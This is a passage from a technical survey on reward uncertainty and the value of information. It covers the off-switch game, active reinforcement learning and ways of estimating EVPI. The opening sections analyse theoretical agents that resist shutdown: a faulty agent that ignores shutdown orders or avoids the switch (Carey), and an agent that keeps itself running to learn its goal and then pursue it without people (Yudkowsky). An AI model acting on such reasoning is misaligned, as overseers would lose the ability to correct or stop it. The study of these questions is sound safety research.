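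A more general form of the original theorem still holds. If the agent's observations add nothing to the person's, some optimal policy always waits. The same is true if the agent can first tell the person everything it has seen, which would raise the average here to 2. But partial remedies can make the agent wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct cases where this happens when the person is better informed, the agent is less informed, or the channel for the agent's messages is slightly richer. In one such case, telling the person the exact version number raises the average from 1 to 4/3, but the agent starts running one kind of code without asking. More information still never lowers the expected reward in optimal play, so the only loss is that the person gets to decide less often.

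Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, allows the agent's model to be wrong. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. For a correctly programmed agent, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. But with probability 0.1, a sign error makes the agent believe that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty agent calculates an EVPI of zero and ignores the person, even when told to shut down. The risky action is actually worth −50 in half of these cases, or 5% of all cases. This lowers the average by 2.5, which the other cases can't offset because no outcome is worth more than 2.

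Forcing the agent to obey shutdown instructions raises the expected value to 0.9, as long as the agent cannot avoid the situation where the switch works. A faulty agent that can avoid it will do so. Carey tries to remove this incentive by rewarding shutdown, but a large reward makes correctly programmed agents shut down too. Compensating the agent for exactly what it expects to lose works if avoiding the switch even slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly increases it.

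The theorem would still apply if the agent's prior covered every mistake that might matter. Carey considers this unrealistic, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable and any shortcut could contain errors. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an agent with no incentive to remove it. Any switch is useful only if some part of the system works, and a small module is easier to check than an entire prior.

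### Objections that accept the theorem

Michael Cohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, does not dispute the mathematics, but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from it. The agent's caution comes from what it expects to learn, not from uncertainty alone. If it expects no further evidence about its reward, it maximises the mean reward function, however uncertain it is. Suppose an action is worth 20 with probability 0.7 and −43 with probability 0.3. The mean is again 1.1, so an agent that cannot consult anyone will act, despite a 30% risk of serious harm. If it could consult a perfect human, the EVPI would be 12.9 and it would wait.

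Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that uncertainty matters only while there is more to learn. Another reader asked whether the agent would need a separate desire to discover its reward function. A reply in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* explains that it would not, because knowing the true function helps it score well on that function. Cohen also warned that the expected information gain soon falls to zero. Shah objected that the theorem Cohen cited covers only the long run, not how quickly the gain falls, and Cohen conceded this. Still, an agent with a finite list of reward functions has only a limited amount to learn, so its reason to wait must eventually fade.

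Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had drawn a more troubling conclusion in *updated deference*, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Besides acting now or accepting shutdown, an agent that is unsure of its reward can keep itself running, learn what it needs from people, and then pursue the resulting goal without them. A capable agent would foresee this and resist shutdown from the start.

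When the action is worth +2 or −1 and the person errs 10% of the time, waiting for their decision is worth 1.23. If the agent could disable the switch and learn the value of U another way, it would get 1.4 minus the cost of learning it, so it should disable the switch if that cost is below 0.17. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

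Yudkowsky considers making the agent believe that it cannot learn its reward from human behaviour. But then it would also learn nothing from a person's decision to press the switch, and it would lose its reason to defer. An agent may also remain unsure after learning all it can. If it thinks people want either paperclips or staples, it may fill half the universe with each, much as the assistant books the mixed restaurant.

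Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley group. Russell argued that finding a rule for learning human values is much easier than writing the values down, just as it is easier to give an algorithm for square roots than the square root of a particular trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress towards an agent that wants the right things, but said it does nothing to make an agent with the wrong rule accept shutdown. Russell also said that an agent that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

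Given the numbers above, both descriptions can be right at different times. An agent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 tolerates an error rate of up to 50%, one with a mean of 2 tolerates less than half a percent, and one that is certain of U tolerates none. The outcome then depends on whether the agent has converged on the truth. If it has, it loses little or nothing by overruling people. Shah says such an agent would be "aligned but not corrigible" and does not find fully updated deference very compelling. Shah worries more that the prior may leave out the true reward function, which is Carey's objection, and that the agent may misread what people do.

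*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example of such misreading. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants shape A, but the robot's prior probability for it is only 0.3. The robot assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone, so someone who wanted shape B would start at the side half the time. When the person puts a block at the side, the probability of shape A rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46. Shape B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have finished shape B at the side. Whenever the robot's prior for shape A is below 1/3, the person has no move that can stop it from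 building shape B, even though shape A is one of the goals it considers.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person is teaching, as in the paperclip example. A teacher who wanted shape B would put the block on top, where the robot could not mistake the goal, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the person wants shape A. They prove that the robot then learns the goal in a single step, whatever its prior, in games where both players can independently match each goal to its own action. Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot would go wrong with people who are not trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot still responds more to what these people do, which gives them more control over the outcome.

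## When the reward is not observed (from 2016)

In the off-switch game, the agent learns about its reward from a person's response. An assistant that books dinners but never hears how they went gets no such response to learn from.

### Planning for the average reward

An agent that will learn nothing more about its reward should plan for the mean reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved this for agents that infer a reward function by watching an expert. The agent assumes that the expert is more likely to take actions with higher Q-values, uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior over reward functions, and then has to act under whatever uncertainty remains.

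The proof uses visit counts. Let f^π(s) be the expected number of times that policy π visits state s, with later visits discounted. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of π is

V(π, R) = Σ f^π(s) R(s),

where the sum runs over the states. The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment, but not on R. Averaging both sides over the possible reward functions therefore replaces R(s) with its mean R̄(s):

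E[V(π, R)] = Σ f^π(s) R̄(s) = V(π, R̄).

Every policy has the same expected value under the uncertain reward as under R̄, so the same policy is optimal for both.

The right choice depends on the average over possible reward functions, not on the most probable one. An assistant that acted on its best guess, "quiet", would book the quiet place, which is worse on average than the mixed one. Ramachandran and Amir similarly argue that when the posterior over reward functions has several peaks, the mean represents it better than the highest peak. The mean has no simple formula in their model, so they estimate it by averaging many reward functions drawn from the posterior. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the resulting policies lost less than those from an earlier method that picks a single reward function.

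Ramachandran and Amir's theorem is slightly broader than its proof supports. It covers several ways of combining an agent's losses from different starting states, but the proof works only when the losses are summed. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses and two starting states. In each state, one action loses 10 only under one hypothesis, and the other action loses 10.2 only under the other hypothesis. If the two losses of 10 fall under different hypotheses, the policy that is best for the mean reward always has a worst loss of 10. Switching one action puts both losses under the same hypothesis. The worst loss is then 10.2 half the time and zero otherwise, or 5.1 on average, so an agent that cared about its worst starting state would prefer to switch.

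The theorem extends to an agent that is also unsure of its environment, as long as its observations give it no information about the reward. The agent can then use the average reward R̄ in place of the reward and keep learning about the transitions. It can't use a fixed average if learning about the environment also gives it information about the reward. For example, if people in towns with late buses tend to prefer lively evenings, an assistant waiting at a bus stop is also learning about its reward.

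In the restaurant example, an assistant that plans for the mean reward loses 3 at each dinner, or 3T over T dinners. One perfect answer before the first dinner, at a cost of c, reduces the loss to c, so the assistant should ask whenever c is below 3T. If c is 20, it should ask when there will be at least seven dinners.

If the person answers correctly only 80% of the time, the assistant still loses 2 per evening after one question, so its total loss, c + 2T, keeps growing with T. The assistant can ask again. If the errors are independent, then over many questions the loss per evening falls by a roughly constant factor with each one, so the best number of questions grows with the logarithm of T.

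### Turner's value of reward information

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, gives this kind of loss a name and a definition. The value of reward information is

VOI = E[V\*(R)] − V\*(R̄),

where V\*(R) is the value of the best policy for R from a given starting state. This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) when only the reward is unknown. The first term is the clairvoyant value, and by the mean-reward theorem the second is the best value without information.

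Like any EVPI, it cannot be negative. Turner's proof takes one line:

V\*(R̄) = max over π of E[V(π, R)] ≤ E[max over π of V(π, R)] = E[V\*(R)].

A corollary elsewhere in the thesis states that optimal value is concave in the reward function, but it is convex. The lemma behind the corollary correctly states that multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies the optimal value by the same number, and that the optimal value for the sum of two reward functions is at most the sum of their optimal values. Functions with these two properties are convex. In the restaurant example, the optimal value is 10 for each of the two possible reward functions but only 7 for their average. Concavity would require the value at the average to be at least 10 and would make the value of reward information zero or negative, contradicting Turner's own result.

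### When the value is small

Turner poses an open question about when the value of reward information is small. Visit counts give a partial answer. Let f_R be the visit counts of an optimal policy for R, let f̄ be those of an optimal policy for R̄, and let f·R be the sum of f(s)R(s) over all states.

1. The mean-optimal policy has value f̄·R̄, which equals E[f̄·R]. So VOI = E[f_R·R − f̄·R], which is the expected regret of the mean-optimal policy.
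2. Split R into R̄ + (R − R̄). Since f̄ is the best choice for R̄, (f_R − f̄)·R̄ is never positive, and leaving it out cannot lower the total. So VOI ≤ E[(f_R − f̄)·(R − R̄)].
3. A sum of products is at most the sum of the sizes of one set of factors times the largest size in the other.

The result is

VOI ≤ E[‖f_R − f̄‖₁ · ‖R − R̄‖∞].

The first factor adds up how much the two policies' visit counts differ across all states. The second is the largest gap between the true and the mean reward in any state.

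For one dinner, the visit counts differ by 2 whatever the person wants, because one place loses a visit and another gains it. The largest reward gap is 4 if the person wants quiet and 6 if they want a lively evening, so the bound is 2 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6) = 9.6. The true value is 3. Step 2 alone gives 4.8. This is also the regret of posterior sampling at a single dinner, because the expression in step 2 is the clairvoyant value minus what an agent earns by drawing a reward function from its prior and following the best policy for it.

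The bound is small in two kinds of cases:

- The possible reward functions nearly agree. Suppose the place that matches the person's mood is worth 7.5, the other 6.5, and the mixed place still 7. The quiet place is now best on average, and the assistant loses 1 whenever the person wants a lively evening. The value of reward information is 0.4 and the bound is 0.48.
- The truth would hardly change what the agent does. If the person's mood raises or lowers the value of every place equally, the visit counts do not differ, so the bound is zero.

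A policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the first factor never exceeds 2/(1 − γ). If no reward is more than 0.01 from its mean and γ = 0.99, the value of reward information is at most 2. For comparison, the agent could earn up to 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

But the bound can be far too high when a good compromise exists. If the mixed place were worth 9.9, the value of reward information would be only 0.1, but the bound would still be 9.6. This is because the clairvoyant assistant would still go to one of the other two places, and their rewards would be as uncertain as before. Step 1 covers this case. The value of reward information is the smallest expected regret that any policy can have if it never learns about the reward. It is therefore small exactly when some single policy does nearly as well, on average, as knowing the reward.

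### Keeping options open until the goal is known

Turner's thesis is mainly about power, an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner measures power at a state as the average optimal value from that state, E[V\*(R)], apart from some rescaling and leaving out the current state's reward. This average is the first term in the value of reward information. Power therefore measures what an agent could achieve if it knew its goal, and the value of reward information is how much less it achieves if it never learns that goal.

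Suppose the mixed restaurant sells a ticket for ten dinners that raises the value of each dinner from 7 to 7.5 but rules out the other places. Buying the ticket lowers the average optimal value from 100 to 75 and the value of knowing the person's taste from 30 to zero. An assistant that will never learn the person's taste should still buy it, because it would earn 75 instead of 70. The additional power from keeping the other places available is useful only to an assistant that expects to learn something about the person's taste.

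Turner also studies games in which a person tells the agent its objective at some later time, and the agent prepares by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives. If the person reveals the objective after t dinners, an assistant without the ticket earns 7t + 10(10 − t) = 100 − 3t. This beats the ticket's 75 only if t is at most 8, so a longer delay weakens the reason to keep options open and eventually removes it. In general, the agent should maximise the mean reward until it learns the objective, plus the average optimal value of the state it is in at that point.

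The assistant without a ticket keeps its options open because it does not know its reward. This reason differs from the one in Turner's best-known theorems, which give conditions under which most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. An agent that follows such a policy already knows its reward.

### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, studies a case between observing every reward and observing none. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to pay c to observe the resulting reward. It receives the reward either way. One of the paper's examples is a clinical trial, where the reward is how well a patient does and finding out requires an expensive test.

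The restaurant assistant can now give up c in reward to learn how much the person enjoyed tonight's dinner. Doing so is pointless at the mixed place, so it has to book the quiet place first, for a total expected loss of 4 + c. If it never checks, it loses 3T over T dinners. Checking is better only if c is below 2 with two dinners left, or below 26 with ten. Asking the person directly for the same c would lower the total loss by 4, because the assistant could ask before choosing a restaurant.

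Krueger and colleagues cite a result that, for bandits, worst-case regret over T steps grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T when rewards are free to observe. A rough calculation of the difference begins with the fact that telling apart two options whose average rewards differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations.

- With free observations, each trial of the worse option loses Δ, so finding the better one loses about 1/Δ in total. Not bothering loses up to ΔT. The worst case is where these are equal, at Δ = 1/√T, with a loss of about √T.
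- With paid observations, finding the better option costs about c/Δ². This equals ΔT at Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), with a loss of about c^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

For a million steps and c = 1, the two losses are about 1,000 and 10,000. An agent that sees its rewards loses little by choosing the worse of two close options. If it must give up reward for each observation, the penalty per observation is the same whether the difference between the options is small or large.

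In a bandit, the best strategy is to give up some reward to make observations at first, then stop observing for good. If an agent doesn't observe the reward at one step, it knows no more at the next and has less time left to use what it could learn, so observing can only become less worthwhile. The hard part is deciding when to stop. Posterior sampling never gives up reward for information, and an agent that considers the value of only one more observation tends to stop too early, as in the example of the two friends.

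One of Krueger and colleagues' rules estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's choice of arm. The agent pays to observe the reward if the total cost of those observations is below some multiple of the expected regret from committing to an arm now. In simulated bandits with 10,000 steps and costs of 2 and 50, this rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it. It was more robust to changes in the cost than the other rules, some of which ignore the cost.

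In an MDP, the agent can also save money by ignoring some rewards entirely. Every game of chess passes through the starting position, so knowing the reward there cannot improve any choice. To find out which rewards matter, Krueger and colleagues compare an agent that knows the reward of a certain action in a certain state with one that does not. They do this in two ways:

- The greedy estimate assumes that both agents otherwise have only the current beliefs.
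- The omniscient estimate assumes that both agents know every other reward.

Suppose an evening out combines a dinner and a concert, each worth 10 or 0 with even odds, and staying at home is worth 16. The evening out is worth 10 on average. Learning that the dinner was good would raise this to only 15, so the agent would still stay at home. The greedy estimate is therefore zero for the dinner and, by the same reasoning, for the concert. But an agent that knew about both would go out when both were good, which has probability 1/4, and gain 4, so the two facts together are worth 1. The omniscient estimate assigns 1 to each fact, which reflects that both matter but counts the same gain twice.

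The agent then observes each reward up to k × E × VOI / c times, where E is the number of episodes left and k is a constant that sets how readily it observes. This formula uses the value of knowing a reward exactly, even though each observation is noisy, and ignores the cost of reaching a state to observe its reward.

Krueger and colleagues tested these rules over 4,096 episodes, with observation costs of 1 and 10. In a long corridor that forks near the end, so that only the last two states were worth observing, both estimates did better than rules that treat all states alike. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they led to higher rewards but made so many observations that they did worse overall once the cost was subtracted. The top method in the chain was a simpler one that simulates several fixed numbers of observations per state and picks the best. At the higher cost,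 never observing the reward also did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the agent's optimistic prior already led it towards the end. Krueger and colleagues do not regard these results as a rigorous evaluation.

### Rewards that only an experiment can reveal

Sometimes an agent has no way to see its reward at the moment it earns it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates to a malaria charity and never sees the person whose life she saves. In Kosoy's setting, finding out about the reward may take a series of actions. Krueger and colleagues' setting is a special case in which the agent can observe the reward immediately by giving up a fixed amount of reward.

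Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything the agent has seen, leaves every policy's expected total reward unchanged, so the same policies remain optimal. But this does not avoid the problem. Kosoy shows that the replacement changes the Bayesian regret, because it also changes what the clairvoyant agent tries to maximise. That agent still knows the true environment but now collects rewards as if it did not.

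In the restaurant example, the expected rewards are 6, 4 and 7. A clairvoyant assistant that maximised these would also book the mixed place and get a reward of 7. The calculated regret would be zero every evening, although the person loses 3. A regret bound for the replaced reward would therefore not measure how much the person loses because the assistant doesn't know what they want.

Kosoy's example has two actions and two equally likely hypotheses. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to a reward of 1 and the second to a reward of 0. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. The starting state has a reward of 1/2, and the agent sees the same thing whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, the clairvoyant agent earns 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 and any other agent earns 5 on average, so the Bayesian regret is 4.5. If the uncertain reward is replaced by its expected value, every agent earns 5 and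 the regret is zero.

No algorithm can learn in this example, because nothing observable distinguishes a good state from a bad one. Kosoy therefore considers only rewards that depend on how the environment would respond to the agent's actions. The main condition is that if a situation is a random mixture of two others, its reward is the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. Kosoy proves that for any such reward, there is an experiment that eventually ends and gives a result that equals the reward on average.

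A person's answers can serve as the experiment. Suppose the reward is 1 if they want quiet and 0 if they don't, and they answer "quiet" or "lively" correctly 80% of the time. If the agent scores "quiet" as 1 and "lively" as 0, the average score is 0.8 when the reward is 1 and 0.2 when the reward is 0. Scoring "quiet" as 4/3 and "lively" as −1/3 makes the average equal the reward in both cases. The agent needs to know the error rate to make this correction.

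Experiments take time and can do damage. In one of Kosoy's illustrations, an agent pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to check its work, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins whatever is inside. The agent should check often enough to learn which levers work, then keep the shutter closed most of the time.

Kosoy proves a regret bound for an agent that can see which state it is in but does not know how states respond to its actions, or therefore what they are worth. One illustration is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal each ball is but has to weigh one to find out which metal is heavier. The algorithm in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is posterior sampling with an experiment between episodes. If H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, its average regret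 per step is at most of order

(log H / H)^(1/3)

for large H. Over H steps, this adds up to about H^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm, which is the same rate as for paid observations in bandits. The constant factor grows with the length of the experiments, the variety of possible reward functions, and how much the agent's prospects depend on its current state.

The agent in this theorem knows how its reward depends on the environment's behaviour and is unsure only about that behaviour. The robot, for example, knows that it should sort by weight. For an assistant to meet this condition, its designer would have to specify in advance how people's answers reveal what they want.

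The bound also assumes that no mistake is permanent, but Kosoy notes that an agent's destruction usually is permanent. A bodyguard robot might reasonably block a bullet that will destroy it, but only if this saves the person it protects. A destroyed robot can't observe anything, so a reward that depends on its possible observations is the same whether the person lives or dies. Kosoy suggests adding an advisor who knows which actions are dangerous, but leaves the proof to later work.

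### An agent that pays for each question about preferences

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, combine an unknown environment with unknown preferences. Their agent has N options, each with two possible outcomes. Outcome 1 of a given option occurs with probability φ, and θ measures how much the person prefers that outcome to the other. The option's expected reward is

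φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ) = 1/2 + 2(φ − 1/2)(θ − 1/2),

which is high when the likelier outcome is also the one the person prefers. With φ = 0.9, it is 0.74 if θ = 0.8 and 0.26 if θ = 0.2. All the φ's and θ's are initially uniform between 0 and 1. The agent sees outcomes but never rewards. At each step it can either take an option or ask the person about one, which costs 1 and brings a noisy yes-or-no answer.

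If an agent never asks, its average θ stays at 1/2 for every option. By the formula, the mean reward is also 1/2 for every option, however much the agent learns about the outcomes. With 16 options, the best one earns about 0.80 per step on average, so an agent that never asks loses about 0.30 per step, and its total loss grows in proportion to T. Each question loses about 1.80, because it subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and uses up a step that could have earned 0.80.

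Posterior sampling never queries the reward, so it loses 0.30 per step forever. It chooses uniformly at random among the options at first, but with three or more options it comes to favour those with predictable outcomes, because their rewards are more likely to be extreme. Jeon and Van Roy state instead that it chooses uniformly at every step. Its average reward is 1/2 in either case.

Jeon and Van Roy also prove that regret grows in proportion to T for an agent that gathers information for a fixed number of steps and then acts on what it has learned. However long the first phase is, there is some chance that it ends with the wrong option looking best, and the agent never corrects the mistake. They compare this to the way companies train language models on human feedback before release.

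This is consistent with Krueger and colleagues' finding that the best strategy is to query the reward for a while and then stop. Their stopping point depends on the number of steps left and on what the agent has seen so far. The problem with Jeon and Van Roy's agent is that it stops at the same point however large T is. The fixed schedule also wastes queries on options that already look poor.

Information-directed sampling, which weighs expected regret against information gained, does ask. Jeon and Van Roy prove that its regret is at most

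√(33 log(4T)) × (|A|T)^(3/4),

where |A| counts both options and questions, so that |A| = 32 when there are 16 options. The average loss per step therefore shrinks to zero. The guarantee takes a very long time to become useful, though. With 16 options, it does not fall below the loss from never asking until about four trillion steps.

In simulations the method did much better. Over ten random problems with 16 options, its regret after t steps was close to 16√t, and Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that √T is the true rate. That would be compatible with the T^(2/3) rate for paid observations, because that rate applies to the worst case, where the gap between the best options is just small enough to be hard to detect. Few problems drawn from a uniform prior are like that. The two agents with fixed schedules explored for 3,200 and 16,000 steps, trying every option and every question about 100 and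 500 times respectively, and still failed to find the best option in a significant number of cases.

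## Can the loss be estimated for a system unsure of human preferences?

In Jeon and Van Roy's problem, an agent that never asks loses 0.30 per step. Anyone can calculate this figure because the problem specifies the distribution of the hidden rewards. A system that serves real people can make the same calculation using reward functions drawn from its own posterior, but the estimate is only as accurate as that posterior.

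### Sampling reward functions

When only the reward is unknown, a program can estimate the EVPI, which Turner calls the value of reward information, in four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Find the best policy for each one, and average the values of these policies under their own reward functions.
3. Average the N reward functions, and find the value of the best policy for this average.
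4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.

With few draws, the estimate is too low on average. A single draw always gives zero, because the average reward function is the draw itself. Two draws from the restaurant prior show the same taste with probability 0.52, which gives an estimate of 0, and different tastes with probability 0.48, which gives 3, so the average estimate is 1.44. The average rises to 2.77 with ten draws and is almost exactly 3 with a hundred. The error comes from step 3, where the program picks the policy that suits these particular draws and then values it on the same draws.

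If the program instead values that policy on a large set of fresh draws, its estimate of the loss is too high on average. After two draws, it would book the quiet place with probability 0.36, the lively place with probability 0.16 and the mixed place otherwise. These bookings are worth 6.16 on average, so the estimate averages 3.84. The true value of 3 lies between the average estimates from the two versions.

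In a large MDP, the solver may also miss the best policy. This lowers the estimate if it happens in step 2 and raises it if it happens in step 3. A solver that always reaches 95% of the best value would lower the restaurant estimate from 3 to 2.85. If the program spent enough extra effort on the single problem in step 3 to solve it exactly, the estimate would drop to 2.5. For an assistant that is 99% sure of "quiet", the true EVPI is 0.1, but solving only step 3 exactly would give 9.5 − 9.9 = −0.4, and EVPI cannot be negative. To prevent this, the program can try the policy from step 3 on every sampled reward function and keep it wherever it beats the solver's own policy. The estimate then cannot be negative, though it can still be too low.

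### Learning only part of the truth

A question or a study usually settles only some of the unknowns. Health economists call the value of learning certain inputs exactly their partial EVPI. Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, define it for inputs x and options d as

E over x [max over d of E[value of d | x]] − max over d of E[value of d].

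The usual estimator has two nested loops. The outer loop draws a value of x. The inner loop draws the remaining unknowns given x, averages the value of each option, and takes the highest average. When the inner loop makes few draws, the highest average is often highest by chance, so this estimator is too high on average.

Suppose a program uses this method to value asking about red or white wine, a question that is actually worth nothing. With two inner draws of the person's mood, the highest average is 10 if the draws agree and 7 if they don't, or 8.56 on average, so the program would report that the question is worth 1.56. With ten inner draws, it would still report 0.23.

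Strong and colleagues measured this bias in a model that compares two drugs and has 19 uncertain inputs. The table shows estimates of the value of learning how often patients respond to each drug.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inner averages, 10 million outer draws | £248 | £0.14 |
| 10 outer × 1,000 inner draws | £233 | £140 |
| 100 outer × 100 inner draws | £223 | £49 |
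| 1,000 outer × 10 inner draws | £352 | £25 |
| Regression on 10,000 draws | £235 | £16 |

With ten inner draws, the bias was about £131. The regression in the last row needs no inner loop. The program draws all the inputs together 10,000 times and records the value of each option. It then fits a curve to each option's values as a function of x. Each run is a noisy measurement of the average value given x, and the curve smooths out the noise. The program takes the highest curve at each sampled x, averages the results, and subtracts the highest overall average value of any option. This took under a second. Strong and colleagues estimate that the nested method would need about ten million model runs for similar accuracy.

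*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* applies the same idea to a model of strokes prevented by cleaner air. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* uses voi, a free R package. The package fits an additive model for up to four inputs and a Gaussian process, a more flexible kind of regression, for five or more.

In the drug model, learning response rates and quality of life is worth £841, and learning how long responses last is worth £536. These add up to more than the £1,047 value of learning everything. In Howard's bidding example, the joint value was higher than the sum, so adding partial values can overestimate or underestimate the total.

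For an MDP the options are whole policies, and there are too many to fit a curve for each. But a policy's visit counts don't depend on the reward function, so a program can instead fit each state's reward as a function of the answer to a question, then solve one planning problem for each fitted reward function.

### Bracketing the best learner

The minimum Bayesian regret is harder to estimate than the EVPI because it depends on the value of the best possible learner. Simulating any workable policy gives a lower bound on that value. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) drew on earlier work on pricing stock options to develop a method for finding an upper bound. Brown and Smith (2022) review the method in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*.

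The method lets the agent see the future but subtracts a penalty for using what it sees. The penalty must average zero for every agent that cannot see the future, including the best learner. A clairvoyant agent could always copy the best learner, so its best value after penalties is an upper bound on the best learner's value. Brown and Smith note that without a penalty the bound is often quite weak. An ideal penalty would make the bound exact, but calculating that penalty requires the value one is looking for, so in practice people use approximations.

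*Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2019) gives a series of penalties for bandits with independent arms. The penalties are easy to compare in the earlier example, which has two evenings, a familiar restaurant that the person enjoys 55% of the time, and a new one with counts of 1 and 1.

| Agent | Value over two evenings |
|---|---|
| Knows the new restaurant's true success rate | 1.303 |
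| Knows only what one visit would reveal about it | 1.217 |
| Foresees results, but earns only what past visits would predict | 1.133 |
| Also pays for foreseeing how its prospects will change | 1.110 |
| Best possible learner | 1.108 |
| Always books the familiar restaurant | 1.100 |

The first row is the ordinary clairvoyant value. The second is lower because two evenings allow only one observation before the last choice. The minimum Bayesian regret is 0.194. Subtracting the fourth row from the first gives a lower bound of 0.192, and subtracting the last row from the first gives an upper bound of 0.203.

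For the ten dinners with a fixed taste, the third penalty already gives the exact answer. The clairvoyant assistant earns only 6 at the quiet place on the first evening, even if it knows that dinner there will go well, because 6 is the expected reward under its initial belief. It earns 90 from the other nine evenings, so the upper bound is 96, which is what the best learner earns.

Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound on regret that depends on the prior, but this method computes one for a particular problem. In one of Min and colleagues' simulations, which had 500 steps and five arms with very different noise levels, their best policy earned 88% of the ordinary clairvoyant value and 94% of a tighter upper bound. It therefore fell short of the clairvoyant value by 12%, and about half of that shortfall was unavoidable for any learner. The tightest penalties take much more computation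 as the number of arms grows. Applying the method to an assistant that asks questions would also require a model of how people answer.

### A confident agent with the wrong probabilities

All these methods average over the agent's own probabilities, so their estimates can be wrong when those probabilities are. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a person wants "quiet", books the quiet place and calculates an EVPI of 0.1. If only 60% of the people for whom it is 99% sure really want quiet, the booking loses 4 on average, forty times the estimate. An assistant with the right probability would have booked the mixed place and lost 3 on average, so the misplaced confidence adds 1 to the loss. More draws and a better solver would not correct this error, because they would only bring the estimate closer to 0.1.

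The same error makes the assistant less likely to ask. When it assigns "quiet" a probability of 60%, a question that people answer correctly 80% of the time is worth 1.0. At 99%, even the answer "lively" would only lower that probability to 96%, so the assistant would calculate the question's value as zero.

An agent's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things turn out to be true. If "quiet" is right on 99% of the occasions when the assistant is 99% sure of it, the average loss on those occasions equals the reported EVPI. To check calibration, someone has to find out what people really wanted. Chajewska and colleagues could do this because they had full interviews with the women they tested their program on.

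### How much each hypothesis counts

Calibrated probabilities are still not enough to estimate the loss, because the EVPI also depends on the size of the rewards under each hypothesis. Multiplying someone's reward function by 10 changes none of their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this ambiguity unproblematic because the order of preferences stays the same. This holds for an agent with one reward function, but when an agent averages several, rescaling one of them can change the order.

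Suppose the "lively" rewards are ten times larger, so that the quiet, lively and mixed places are worth 0, 100 and 70 to someone in a lively mood. If the probability of "quiet" is still 0.6, their expected values are 6, 40 and 32.2, and the assistant should now book the lively place instead of the mixed one. The clairvoyant value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, so the EVPI doubles from 3 to 6. Adding a constant to all the "lively" rewards would change neither the best booking nor the EVPI, because it would raise the clairvoyant value and the expected value of every booking by the same amount.

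People's mistakes don't reveal the scale of their utilities either. In the logistic model, the chance of an error depends only on λ multiplied by the difference in utility, so a reliable person with weak preferences can make the same choices as an unreliable person with strong ones. Minimax regret also depends on the scale, even though it doesn't use probabilities. With the larger "lively" rewards, choosing the mixed place could lose 30 and choosing the lively place only 10, so the minimax choice changes too.

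One remedy is to rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1, as Chajewska and colleagues did with each woman's utilities. This assumes that everyone cares equally about getting their best outcome instead of their worst. It also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the list includes a three-hour lecture, worth 0 to someone who wants quiet and −30 to someone who wants a lively evening. For the second person, rescaling shrinks the difference between the quiet and lively places to a quarter of its former size. The assistant then books the quiet place, and the EVPI falls from 3 to 1 in the original units.

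Another remedy is to use a common unit, such as money. In Strong and colleagues' drug model, a year of life in full health is worth £10,000, which puts medical benefits and costs on one scale. Someone has to choose that rate, and a different rate would change the EVPI. If the unit is what people would pay for a better evening, richer people's preferences count for more.

An assistant could also ask the person to choose before they know what mood they will be in. A person who expects to want quiet with probability 0.6 might be indifferent between the quiet and lively places for an evening next month. Then 6 must equal 4 times the unknown factor, so the factor is 1.5. This works only if people can predict their moods and compare them fairly. It doesn't help when the hypotheses describe two different people the assistant might be serving.

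When nobody can determine the scale, an analyst can still report how much the results depend on it. The mixed place remains the best booking for any scale factor between about 0.64 and 3.5, and the EVPI rises from 2.6 to 6 over that range.

### Evidence that disagrees

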